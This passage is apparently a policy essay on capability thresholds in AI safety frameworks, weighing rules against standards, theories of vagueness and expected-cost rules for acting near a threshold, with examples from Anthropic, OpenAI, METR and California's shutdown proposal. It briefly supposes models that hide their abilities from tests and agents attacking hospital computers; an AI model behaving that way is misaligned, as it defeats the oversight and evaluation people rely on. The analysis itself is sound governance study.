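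OpenAI therefore still has a threshold when it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model is High or Critical. Either it applies a consistent boundary that it has not stated, or its decisions depend partly on chance.

Deciding case by case could still be better than fixing the boundary in advance. The philosopher Frederick Schauer defended fixed rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), while accepting that they sometimes give the wrong result. A restaurant's ban on dogs, for example, excludes a quiet dog that would bother nobody. But someone who ignores a rule whenever it seems wrong is deciding case by case, and may make more mistakes than someone who follows it.

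Suppose a threshold misclassifies 10 models in 100. A developer allowed to override it corrects 8 of these errors but wrongly exempts 15 other models, leaving 17 errors. Each exemption may have seemed reasonable at the time, as xAI's did when it released a coding model that did not meet the company's limit on dishonesty. If the developer had wrongly exempted only 3 models, it would have made 5 errors and done better than the rule. Schauer's defence is therefore strongest when there is reason to distrust the people who would make the exceptions.

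The amount of work each approach takes also matters. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret and apply, so the better choice depends partly on how many cases there will be. Suppose experts need 100 days to work out a good numerical threshold but only 20 to write a standard, and that checking each model takes 1 day under the threshold and 11 under the standard. The threshold takes less time overall if there are more than eight models to check.

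| Models to assess | Total days with a rule | Total days with a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 | 53 |
| 8 | 108 | 108 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,120 |

Tests of AI capability become outdated quickly, so a developer that releases three advanced models a year might have to replace its rule before the rule has saved any work.

Kaplow's other argument favours rules, because people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, but it cannot easily predict whether the finished model will give "meaningful" help to novices. Unclear duties can also reduce compliance after an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

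### Choosing between neighbouring numbers

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov imagine people agreeing on where numbers between 0 and 1 start to count as "close to 1". The group could choose 3/4 or 3001/4000, and would have no principled reason to prefer either. They conclude that anyone who needs a definite rule must choose arbitrarily, and that doing so is rational.

Their example deliberately gives the group no purpose for the boundary. In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021), the legal scholar Adam Kolber shows how much a purpose can help. Someone asked to pick out the tall women from a line of 100 cannot do it sensibly without knowing whether the women are needed to reach a high shelf or to play professional basketball. Kolber complains that American jurors may similarly have to separate manslaughter from murder by how reckless the defendant was, usually without knowing what sentence each verdict brings.

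Whether a gain of 6 percentage points is "meaningful" likewise depends on what the developer will do in response. A developer might reasonably require a gain of 2 points to trigger a few extra tests and 20 points to halt development. A developer that later changes these consequences has a reason to reconsider its threshold. Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause, for instance, reduced the downside of setting a low capability threshold.

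A threshold can also become arbitrary when the cases it covers change. Kolber describes an old rule that lets American police arrest someone for a felony without a warrant. When the rule arose, even kidnapping was not a felony. The category later grew to include many less serious crimes, but the Supreme Court still applied the rule to all felonies in 1976. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations has a similar problem, since it covers more and more models that are not among the most advanced.

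A clear purpose usually narrows the choice of threshold to a range, within which small differences may hardly matter. Suppose the combined cost of missed dangers and needless safeguards is lowest at a threshold of 6 points and rises with the square of the distance from 6. If a threshold of 7 costs an extra $1 million a year, a threshold of 6.1 costs only an extra $10,000. A regulator that cannot justify choosing 6 over 6.1 therefore loses little by picking either, although the choice may matter a great deal to a developer whose model adds 6.05 points.

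The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to choose a conspicuous number from such a range. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Noon was no better a meeting time than 12.10, but each person could expect the other to think of it.

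Governments and companies can communicate, but they still benefit from a number that everyone recognises. California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶ operations, so a developer can plan for one compute threshold instead of three. A round number may also be easier to defend against lobbying. If a legislature moved a threshold to 1.2 × 10²⁶ to spare one company, the next company could ask for 1.3 × 10²⁶, and the legislature would have no obvious place to stop.

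The difference between none and some is conspicuous too. Schelling observed that armies could more easily agree to use no poison gas than to use a limited amount, because a limited amount raises questions about how much and where. The cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues proposed has the same advantage because it starts at a model's first complete simulated attack.

Schelling's argument can justify choosing 10²⁶ over 1.1 × 10²⁶, but not over 10²⁵, which is just as round. A conspicuous number may also have little to do with the threshold's purpose, as with xAI's limit of 50 per cent on a dishonesty test.

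### Smooth and bumpy laws

The developer whose model adds 6.05 points might accept that a threshold of 6 is reasonable and still object to facing much stricter duties than a competitor at 5.95. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, Kolber (2016) calls such rules bumpy. A law is bumpy if a gradual change in what someone does sometimes makes no difference to the legal consequence and sometimes makes a dramatic one, like an ordinary light switch. It is smooth if a gradual change in what someone does leads to a gradual change in the consequence, like a dimmer switch.

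In Arkansas, someone who sells drugs 1,000 feet from a school may face up to ten extra years in prison. At 1,001 feet, the seller faces none of them. Yet a sale 100 feet from the school carries the same possible increase as one 900 feet away. Kolber calls the gap between the punishment someone receives and the punishment the best theory recommends a "rounding error", though a serious one. In *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, Eisenberg describes criminal law as full of such jumps in punishment, even though the law values proportionality.

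Replacing a number with a vague standard doesn't make a law's effects more gradual. A flat $100 fine for driving above 60 miles per hour takes effect all at once, and so does a flat $100 fine for driving at an "unsafe" speed. A fine of $10 for each mile per hour above the limit rises gradually, although it still uses an exact number. The objection that a compute threshold treats similar models differently would therefore also apply to "significant capability" if that standard imposed the same duties all at once.

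Lawmakers have sometimes successfully replaced a sharp legal threshold with a gradual scale. American courts often used to refuse all compensation to accident victims who were even slightly at fault. Most states now reduce the compensation according to the victim's share of the fault, so a small error in the court's estimate of that share usually causes only a small error in the payment.

### A stepped policy and a rising one

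A simplified example shows what smoothing might gain and cost in AI. Suppose a regulator wants developers to spend $1 million a year on safeguards for each percentage point their model adds to novices' success rate. Four developers have models that add 2, 5.5, 6.5 and 11 points. The regulator considers three policies:

- **One step.** A developer spends nothing below 6 points and $12 million from 6 points upwards.
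- **Three steps.** The required spending is $1.5 million below 3 points, $4.5 million from 3, $7.5 million from 6 and $10.5 million from 9.
- **Rising.** The required spending is $1 million multiplied by the measured number of points.

The table gives spending in millions of dollars. Each error is the average difference between what developers spend and what the regulator ideally wants them to spend.

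| Model's true gain | Ideal spending | One step | Three steps | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5.5 points | 5.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 6.5 points | 6.5 | 12 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 11 points | 11 | 12 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Average error with accurate tests | | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average error if every score is 1 point too low | | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |

The one-step policy has large errors even when the tests are perfect. If the tests read a point too low, this policy also leaves the 6.5-point model with no safeguards. The three-step policy removes most of the error, and with the inaccurate tests it does as well as the rising policy.

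Smoothing changes who has a reason to manipulate the tests. Suppose each developer can lower its score by a point. Under the one-step policy, only the developer at 6.5 points benefits, but it saves $12 million. With three steps, the same developer saves $3 million. Under the rising policy, all four developers save $1 million each. If manipulation costs $2 million, including the risk of getting caught, no developer profits from it under the rising policy, while one does under each of the other two. If it costs only $500,000, all four profit under the rising policy.

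The rising policy is also more expensive to run. Suppose a quick test costs $100,000 and is accurate to within 1.5 points, while a precise test costs $1 million. If the quick scores happen to be right, a regulator with one step can use them to classify the models at 2 and 11 points and needs precise tests only for the two near the threshold, for a total of $2.4 million. With three steps, the model at 2 points also needs a precise test, and the total is $3.4 million. The rising policy needs a precise score for every model, which costs $4 million.

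These results depend on the assumption that the need for safeguards rises steadily with capability. If building a weapon requires ten difficult steps, a model that helps with nine may add little risk until it can help with the tenth, at which point a sudden increase in safeguards would be appropriate. Kolber accepts such exceptions because he wants laws to match the best theory of their purpose, whether that makes them smooth or bumpy.

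Some safeguards also work only as a whole. Securing half of a developer's servers doesn't protect a model from theft if thieves can copy it from the other half. A developer cannot partly publish a model's weights either, because anyone who downloads them can keep them. Kolber notes a similar limit in criminal law, where the first night in prison makes a much greater difference than the thousandth.

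He also lists cost, advance notice and discretion among the disadvantages of smoothing. A judge who may impose any sentence from zero to twenty years can fit the sentence to the crime, but has more room for bias than one limited to a narrower range. The problem would be worse if a safety framework let a developer choose the exact strength of its own safeguards. A few fixed levels, as in the three-step policy, might be a good compromise. OpenAI did something similar when it gave different groups of users different degrees of access to GPT-6 Astra.

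### When vagueness is useful

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues that precision can itself be arbitrary. As Lanius explains in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, judges may make some arbitrary decisions under a vague law, but legislators don't have to set precise thresholds they cannot justify.

A law against child neglect could forbid parents to leave a child under 12 alone for more than 30 minutes. This would punish the parents of a sensible 11-year-old who read at home for an hour, but not parents who left a toddler beside a river for 20 minutes. This rule is arbitrary because age and time are poor proxies for neglect, and changing the figures to 11 years or 25 minutes would not help much. A ban on "neglect" would let a court consider the child and the danger.

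Endicott's *Vagueness in Law* (2000) also argues that vagueness is a feature of law itself and not merely of legal language. Legislators therefore can't expect to remove it just by inserting a number. The European compute threshold, for example, is a number, but there are doubts about what counts towards it.

Roy Sorensen, another philosopher, denies that vagueness has any function in law. He thinks its defenders confuse it with generality. The word "person" is general because it applies to children, pianists and millionaires, but a word can cover many kinds of case without having many borderline ones. Sorensen also separates cases that more investigation could settle from absolute borderline cases, which no investigation could settle. He accepts that a law can usefully leave the first kind to a judge. In an absolute borderline case, however, the judge cannot discover the answer but must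 give one anyway, and Sorensen concludes that the judge therefore has to be insincere.

Sorensen's distinction is close to the one between measurement uncertainty and vagueness. On his view, letting OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decide whether a precisely measured gain is "meaningful" achieves nothing useful.

Lanius replies that besides reporting a fact, a verdict declares someone's legal status and sometimes creates new law, so a judge can sincerely decide a case that existing law leaves open. Vague wording also saves legislators time and lets judges deal with situations nobody foresaw.

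This reply fits some AI cases well. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, it was deciding which safeguards to apply and did not have to claim that the system had crossed the threshold. But Lanius's defence is more convincing for a court than for a developer. Legislators have good reason to let an impartial judge decide either way, and much less reason to give that freedom to a company that loses money if it decides one way.

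### California's proposed shutdown orders

A California proposal shows where a standard can be more useful than a number. In November 2026, a state agency advised by four outside experts recommended letting officials order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain their systems.

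Under California's proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control before acting, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would also have to use the least restrictive measures that would remove the threat. Suppose a company's AI agents are breaking into hospital computers and the company will not stop them. If cutting the agents' internet access would end the attack, officials could not shut down all the company's models. Legislators would struggle to write in advance a numerical rule that gave the right response to every such emergency.

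The standard still has borderline cases. A 90 per cent chance of a mass-casualty attack tomorrow is clearly an imminent catastrophic threat, but a 10 per cent chance within six months may not be.

The proposal limits the harm from a wrong decision. A developer could challenge an order in court and seek a temporary injunction, and officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. A company might therefore lose a few days of business because of a mistaken order, while a mistaken refusal to issue one could allow a catastrophe. The risk of abuse remains, because an order would take effect before a court reviewed it. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance, which could gradually make the standard more precise, though this will take a long time if emergencies are rare.

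The same proposal uses a numerical deadline for reporting. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days. This division makes sense on Kaplow's account, because reports should be much more common than shutdowns and officials can easily check a deadline. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature adopts them, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

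### Comparing AI with war

Armies have more experience than AI developers in applying both numbers and standards to decisions about lives. The debates about casualty limits are only an analogy for AI thresholds, but several of the problems are similar.

In both fields, people can start to treat a threshold as permission. Some Israeli officers reportedly stopped asking whether a target justified the expected civilian deaths if the number was within a limit. A developer could similarly stop looking for dangers once a model scored below a threshold. But this does not have to happen. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though the model's result in the planning trial was within the range the company had called acceptable.

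Experts can also disagree widely when they have only a standard, as Statman and colleagues found when they asked about acceptable civilian deaths. Researchers could measure disagreement about AI in a similar way, by giving evaluators from several organisations the same test results and asking which safeguards the model needs.

Compute thresholds that only trigger closer examination resemble the American practice of referring strikes above a casualty cut-off to a senior commander. In both fields, referral helps less if the senior reviewer has the same incentives as the junior one, which is a particular concern when both reviewers work for the AI developer.

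Decisions that are acceptable individually can also add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose five companies each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Together they create a risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year, or about 1 in 200 over a decade. Every company could stay within its own limit while the public faced about five times that risk each year. Someone would have to be responsible for the total, as with casualties across a whole war.

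The reasons for using a number are weaker for AI developers than for military officers. Officers may have to judge many strikes a day, some of them within minutes, while a developer usually assesses a few advanced models a year and can take weeks over each. The developer therefore has less need for a quick rule and has time for the careful judgement that a standard requires.

The harm from AI is also harder to learn from. Military staff can estimate how many people are in a building and sometimes count the dead afterwards. A reckless AI release may cause no harm. If five companies each released one model a year, and each release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, we would expect one catastrophe every 200 years on average. Decades without a disaster would then be weak evidence that the companies had set their thresholds well. Regulators would have to examine the evidence and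 reasoning behind each decision instead of waiting to see the results.

Armies judge their own attacks and AI developers judge their own models, so neither is impartial. But developers also sell the models they assess, and a strict decision can cost them revenue and let a competitor overtake them. This makes Schauer's case for a binding rule stronger for AI, even though developers have less need to decide quickly.

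Independent assessment could reduce the conflict of interest without replacing judgement with a number. However, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. California's proposal would require the state to license auditors and asks it to consider assigning them to evaluations itself. Legislators would have less reason to distrust auditors' judgement about a vague threshold if auditors did not depend on a developer's goodwill for work.

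## How to treat a model near a threshold

Even an independent auditor may be unable to tell which side of a threshold a model is on. If the test results are imprecise, the auditor can compare the downsides of needless safeguards with those of leaving a dangerous model without them. If the threshold's wording is vague, someone also has to decide what it means, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct answer.

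### Three theories of vagueness

The sorites argument relied on the premise that a tenth of a percentage point never turns trivial help into meaningful help. Suppose everyone agrees that a gain of less than 2 points in novices' success rate is not meaningful and that a gain of more than 10 points is. Suppose also that a perfect test shows a new model adds exactly 6 points.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, think the premise is false. On their view, "meaningful" has an exact boundary, perhaps at 5.3 points, and vagueness is only our ignorance of where it lies. According to *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox* (Dinis, 2017), Williamson argues that nobody can ever know its location.

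Many people find this hard to believe. A word's meaning usually depends on how people use it, and nobody uses "meaningful" as if a tenth of a point could matter. Epistemicists also struggle to explain why the boundary is at 5.3 rather than 5.4. Dinis thinks they should at least give some reason to expect it in one place rather than another.

If epistemicism is true, a developer can treat the boundary like any other unknown quantity. If it considers every position between 2 and 10 points equally likely, there is a 50 per cent chance that the 6-point model is over the threshold and a 12.5 per cent chance that a 3-point model is. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, interpret epistemicism as implying that more information may help reveal the boundary. But if Williamson is right that the boundary cannot be known, the developer should not pay for tests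 to find it.

Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, think vague words have incomplete meanings. "Meaningful" could acceptably be completed in many ways, such as "at least 4 points" or "at least 6.5 points". A sentence is true if it is true on all of these definitions, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Every definition has a boundary, so the sorites premise is false on all of them. But the boundary differs between definitions, so no particular tenth of a point is the boundary on all of them.

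Critics find this result strange, because it is true that some tenth of a point makes the difference but not true of any particular tenth that it does. Dinis remarks that this looks like a step back towards epistemicism.

For a supervaluationist, it is neither true nor false that the 6-point model gives meaningful assistance, so whether the developer must apply safeguards depends on how it has phrased its obligation. If it must apply them when a model gives meaningful assistance, the condition is not clearly met. If it must apply them unless it can truthfully state that the model gives no meaningful assistance, it has to apply them, because it cannot truthfully state that. The theory also rules out restricting the 6-point model on this ground while exempting a 7-point model, because on every acceptable definition the 7-point model gives meaningful assistance if the 6-point model does.

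The same method helps with wording that is merely incomplete. In July 2026, Kwa estimated with a simple model that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers 2.83 times as productive. Research also needs computing power, so by another researcher's formula, this would make research and development as a whole only 1.77 times as fast. "AI has doubled the speed of research" is therefore true of each researcher's output but false of the company's progress. Anthropic's policy refers to progress in capabilities, which rules out the first reading but leaves several others possible.

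Degree theorists hold that a sentence can be partly true. As the gain rises from 2 to 10 points in 80 steps, "this model gives no meaningful assistance" might go steadily from completely true to completely false. Each step of the sorites argument is then 98.75 per cent true, which is why each step seems convincing, but the small losses of truth add up over the 80 steps.

Degrees of truth are too exact. Nobody can explain why the claim about the 6-point model should be 50 per cent true rather than 52. Some versions also have odd consequences. In Stephen Kleene's logic, which has one value between true and false, "this model gives meaningful assistance and it does not" gets the middle value for a borderline model, although it looks like a contradiction.

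A half-true claim differs from one with a 50 per cent chance of being true, because no hidden fact could settle whether the half-true claim is true or false. A degree theorist could recommend medium-strength safeguards for the 6-point model, if such safeguards are of any use.

### A grey zone with doubtful edges

In the example, the doubtful cases ran from 2 to 10 points, but "doubtful" is vague too. If a gain of 1.9 points is clearly trivial, a gain of 2.0 seems clearly trivial as well. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Bertrand Russell, whom Dinis quotes, considered a proposal never to use a word in its "penumbra", the range where it is questionable whether the word applies. He rejected it because the penumbra has no exact limits either.

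None of the three theories avoids the problem entirely. An epistemicist can say that the grey zone has exact but unknown edges, which is as hard to believe as an exact boundary for "meaningful". A supervaluationist has to say which definitions are acceptable, and "acceptable" is vague. A degree theorist has to say where a sentence stops being completely true.

A developer that sends every model scoring between 2 and 10 points to a panel of reviewers has replaced one doubtful boundary with two. This can still be an improvement, because mistakes at the new boundaries matter less. If there is only a single threshold at 6 points, a difference of a tenth of a point can determine whether a model gets full safeguards or none. A model that falls just outside the review range, at 1.9 points, misses a review that would probably have cleared it anyway. The developer can choose the limits of this range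 without claiming that doubt begins exactly there.

### Deciding when there is no fact to find

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks how to act when a question that matters to the decision has no determinate answer. He borrows an imaginary machine called the Cabinet from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A selfish man named Alpha will enter it and someone named Omega will come out, but it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that costs about $100 now and will pay Omega thousands.

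Williams gives each outcome a value for Alpha:

| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha a 50 per cent chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing would have an expected value of −40, so he should invest. In the Cabinet, there is no such probability to use in the calculation.

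Williams considers four ways Alpha might respond to a series of such offers: always invest, never invest, invest only if the prize is large enough, or sometimes accept and sometimes refuse the same offer. Always investing treats Omega as definitely Alpha, and never investing treats him as definitely someone else. Investing only above a certain prize makes sense for an epistemicist or a degree theorist, who can weigh the prize by a probability or a degree. People who reject both theories, as supervaluationists do, are left with the fourth option, inconsistency. Williams tries to show how inconsistency could be rational, though he does not claim to prove that it is right.

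In Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, an arbitrary choice limits how the person may choose later. If this applies to AI, two developers with identical 6-point models could reasonably make different decisions, but a developer that restricted its model in January could not use a competitor's popular new product as a reason to exempt an identical model in June. Williams thinks one version of his theory, in which people judge arbitrarily when forced to act, handles indeterminacy in law well.

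Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*. She argues that no rule of rationality essentially connects what someone does at different times, so an earlier arbitrary choice cannot by itself bind a later one. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) compares three kinds of view about what to do when it is indeterminate what someone morally ought to do. Bales (2017) gives a counterexample to two existing accounts of when an option is worth choosing if it is indeterminate whether it is permissible.

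A developer has a reason to be consistent even if Moss is right, because governments and customers rely on its earlier decisions to predict what it will do. It could publish each decision on a borderline model and treat it as a precedent.

Alpha cares about whether Omega is really him, which is indeterminate, but a developer should care about how much harm its model will cause. The 6-point model will cause the same harm whatever "meaningful" means. When it is indeterminate whether the word applies, the developer can ask directly whether the safeguards would prevent enough harm to outweigh their drawbacks. It should not do this when the word clearly applies, because it could then use a convenient harm estimate to escape a commitment.

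### Who should settle the meaning

A developer that chooses the meaning of its own threshold will be tempted to choose one that suits it. Dobbe and colleagues argue more generally that mathematics alone cannot resolve vagueness about whether an AI system is safe. They connect three views of vagueness with different ways of responding to the people a system affects:

- People who think there is an exact but unknown answer tend to study users' behaviour and infer their preferences.
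- People who think some values cannot be compared emphasise the right to refuse a system.
- People who think that communities determine what words mean often look for outcomes that are fair to different groups.

Dobbe and colleagues find each response incomplete. A refusal, for instance, leaves open what a better system would look like. They want developers to give affected people ways to object throughout a system's development, and to change its specification in response. Some of these decisions are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which the options are similarly important but too different to rank or call equal.

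Their essay is about AI systems in general, but the approach fits disagreements over a word such as "meaningful". A biosecurity official might want "meaningful" to start at 2 points, while a university biologist who would lose useful answers might prefer 10. A discussion might reveal that the biologist mostly needs answers that the safeguards could still allow, whereas a compromise at 6 would not show that either was wrong.

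Discussion takes time and may not end in agreement, and some of the evidence about weapons is too dangerous to share widely. Discussion is therefore more practical when a developer is writing its framework than when a model is finished but not yet released. The framework would still need a default for cases that nobody foresaw.

### Weighing a miss against needless safeguards

Measurement uncertainty is easier to handle, because there is a true value and the developer can estimate the probability that it is above the threshold. Let p be that probability, C the loss from needless safeguards, and M the loss from a miss, which is leaving a model over the threshold without safeguards.

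1. If the developer applies the safeguards, they are needless only when the model is below the threshold. The expected cost is (1 − p) × C.
2. If it does not apply them, it pays for a miss only when the model is over the threshold. The expected cost is p × M.
3. The safeguards are worth applying when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C.
4. Rearranging this gives the rule:

p > C ÷ (C + M)

M is the expected harm the safeguards would prevent minus their cost, not the full cost of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the safeguards would reduce its probability by 1 in 10,000, they would prevent $100 million of expected harm.

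METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic can serve as an example. The estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic's threshold is 2. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of a quantity, suits a ratio like this one. Its spread follows from the width of the interval:

(ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.159

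With the curve centred on 1.9, the threshold of 2 is (ln 2 − ln 1.9) ÷ 0.159, or about 0.32, standard deviations above the centre, so the chance that the true pace exceeds 2 is about 37 per cent.

If a miss costs five times as much as needless safeguards, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17 per cent. The probability here is 37 per cent, so Anthropic should treat the model as if it had crossed. If needless safeguards cost $10 million, the expected cost is $6.3 million with safeguards and $18.5 million without them. The ratio doesn't have to be five, because at 37 per cent safeguards are worthwhile whenever a miss costs more than about 1.7 times as much as needless safeguards.

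For each cost ratio, the table shows the estimate at which a company should start to act, assuming every estimate has the same spread as METR's. The last column shows how often a company whose true pace is only 1.5 would act needlessly.

| Cost of a miss, relative to needless safeguards | Cut-off probability | Act from an estimate of | Needless action at a true pace of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.00 | 4% |
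| 2 times | 33% | 1.87 | 8% |
| 5 times | 17% | 1.71 | 20% |
| 19 times | 5% | 1.54 | 43% |
| 100 times | 1% | 1.38 | 70% |

A company could also set its trigger by choosing the share of misses it is willing to accept. If the true pace is exactly 2 and the company wants to miss this only 5 per cent of the time, it has to act once its estimate reaches 2 × e^(−1.645 × 0.159), or about 1.54. The trigger is the same when a miss is considered 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

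### What the calculation assumes

The 37 per cent figure depends on treating a confidence interval as a set of probabilities for the true pace. This is reasonable for someone who had no strong opinion beforehand, but someone with good reason to expect a slower or faster pace would get a different result.

The chance of a doubling also depends on the choice of curve. METR's 1.9 is below the middle of its interval, even on a logarithmic scale. Centring the curve on the middle, about 2.05, raises the chance to 56 per cent. Infobae also reports METR's overall judgement of about twice the earlier pace, which would put the chance near one half. All these figures are well above 17 per cent, so they lead to the same decision.

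METR's choice of data could change the decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. With an estimate of 1.4 and the same spread, the chance of exceeding 2 would be about 1 per cent, and a miss would have to be about 80 times as bad as needless safeguards to justify acting.

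The rule also treats a pace of 1.99 as harmless and 2.01 as fully dangerous, though the risk probably differs very little between them. A company can use the calculation to apply a threshold it has already chosen, but not to show that 2 was the right number.

### When the answer depends on the wording

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what the current pace should be compared with. In the earlier example, the current pace was 1.9 times the baseline average, but only about 1.6 times both the pace in the faster half of the baseline period and the estimated pace without AI. These comparisons give very different probabilities.

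| Comparison | Current pace needed, relative to the baseline average | Chance that Anthropic has crossed | Act if a miss costs 5 times as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the baseline period | 2.0 times | 37% | Yes |
| Faster half of the baseline period | 2.4 times | 7% | No |
| Estimated pace without AI | 2.7 times | 2% | No |

Centring the curve on 2.05 would raise the two lower figures to 16 and 5 per cent, both still below the cut-off, though the first only just.

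Averaging the readings gives a result that depends on how they are weighted. With equal weights, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is about 15 per cent, and Anthropic should not act. If the first reading gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the chance is about 21 per cent, and Anthropic should act. An epistemicist can accept such weights as probabilities about what the policy really means, but a supervaluationist would reply that there is no fact about which reading is the right one. Under Williams's theory, which he calls "anti-compromise", Anthropic would choose one reading and keep to it.

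The threshold's purpose can help decide which comparison to use. If Anthropic mainly wants enough time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, the total pace of progress matters whatever causes it, which favours a comparison with past progress. If it mainly wants to detect AI systems that help build better AI systems, comparing the pace to what it would be without AI is more informative. The policy seems to have both purposes, so Anthropic might do best to set a separate threshold for each.

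### Presuming that a model has crossed

A developer can presume that a model has crossed a threshold unless tests rule this out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This applies the rule of weighing a missed crossing against needless safeguards, with a low cut-off for acting. If ruling out a crossing requires 95 per cent confidence, the developer is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as needless safeguards. On METR's figures, Anthropic would have needed an estimate below 1.54 to avoid acting. Anthropic's own estimate of 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5 would have been too high if it had the same spread as METR's.

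The presumption gives the developer a reason to run better tests, since the developer gains from a clear result. The presumption works badly if no test can produce a clear result. Once models can get high scores on every available test, or can hide their abilities, a developer may be unable to rule anything out. The developer would then apply the same safeguards to every new model, and outsiders would learn little from this.

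### Safety margins and alert thresholds

A safety margin is a gap between the level that triggers action and the level that the developer considers dangerous. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify the margin's size, but requires it to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understate the model's abilities, and safeguards that people bypass.

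The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework used alert thresholds, which are test results indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the company tests it again. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, although Google DeepMind did not think it had reached the dangerous level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

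An alert threshold has to allow for both errors in tests and progress between them. Suppose a developer considers a gain of 10 percentage points in novices' success rate dangerous. Its tests may be wrong by 2 points, its models improve by up to 1 point a month, and it tests every three months. It should set the alert threshold at 10 − 2 − 3, or 5 points. If progress doubles, the developer has to lower the threshold to 2 points, or test every six weeks to keep it at 5.

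The margin is therefore reliable only if the forecast of progress is. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months. But according to Infobae, it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

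A fixed margin and a presumption can initially require action at the same estimate, but only the presumption adjusts automatically as tests improve. If METR halved the spread of its estimate, a company that needed 95 per cent confidence that a model was below the threshold would act at estimates of 1.75 and above, instead of 1.54. A company with a fixed margin would still act at 1.54 until it revised its framework. Outsiders can check a fixed number more easily, but a presumption gives companies a reason to measure more precisely.

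### A separate cut-off for each safeguard

The same probability can justify some safeguards and not others. Suppose a developer is considering two measures:

- Extra monitoring costs $2 million if it is needless, while failing to monitor a model over the threshold costs $98 million. The cut-off is 2 ÷ 100, or 2 per cent.
- A three-month delay costs $400 million if it is needless, while failing to delay a model over the threshold costs $600 million. The cut-off is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40 per cent.

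At 37 per cent, the developer should add the monitoring but not delay the model. If further tests raised the probability to 45 per cent, it should do both. This approach has the advantages of graduated safeguards, and nobody has to invent intermediate levels of danger. But the developer has to estimate the consequences of each measure separately, and some measures depend on each other. For example, the delay may be worth much less once the monitoring is in place.

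A needless safeguard also costs less if the developer will soon need it anyway. A company that expects to cross a threshold within six months loses little by building its security systems now, since it would have to pay for most of the work later. C is therefore smaller when capabilities are rising quickly, which strengthens the case for acting early.

### Outside review

An outside reviewer can check a developer's estimate of the probability, its assessment of the consequences and its interpretation of the threshold, all of which the developer might choose to suit itself. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic invited METR to examine its August claim that its models had not reached the threshold, and METR's answer was more cautious than Anthropic's.

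When a threshold's wording doesn't settle a case, reviewers can publish a verdict for each reasonable reading, so that readers know whether a disagreement is about the evidence or the policy. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions, although Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

Review is also slow. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks for one company. Reviewers could not do this for every model, so a developer might reserve this kind of review for models that pass an alert threshold and apply safeguards that are easy to add in the meantime.

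| Treatment | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Presume the model has crossed unless ruled out | Doubt that the developer can reduce with better tests | Catches every model if no test can rule anything out |
| Safety margin or alert threshold | Known test errors and steady progress | Too small if progress speeds up |
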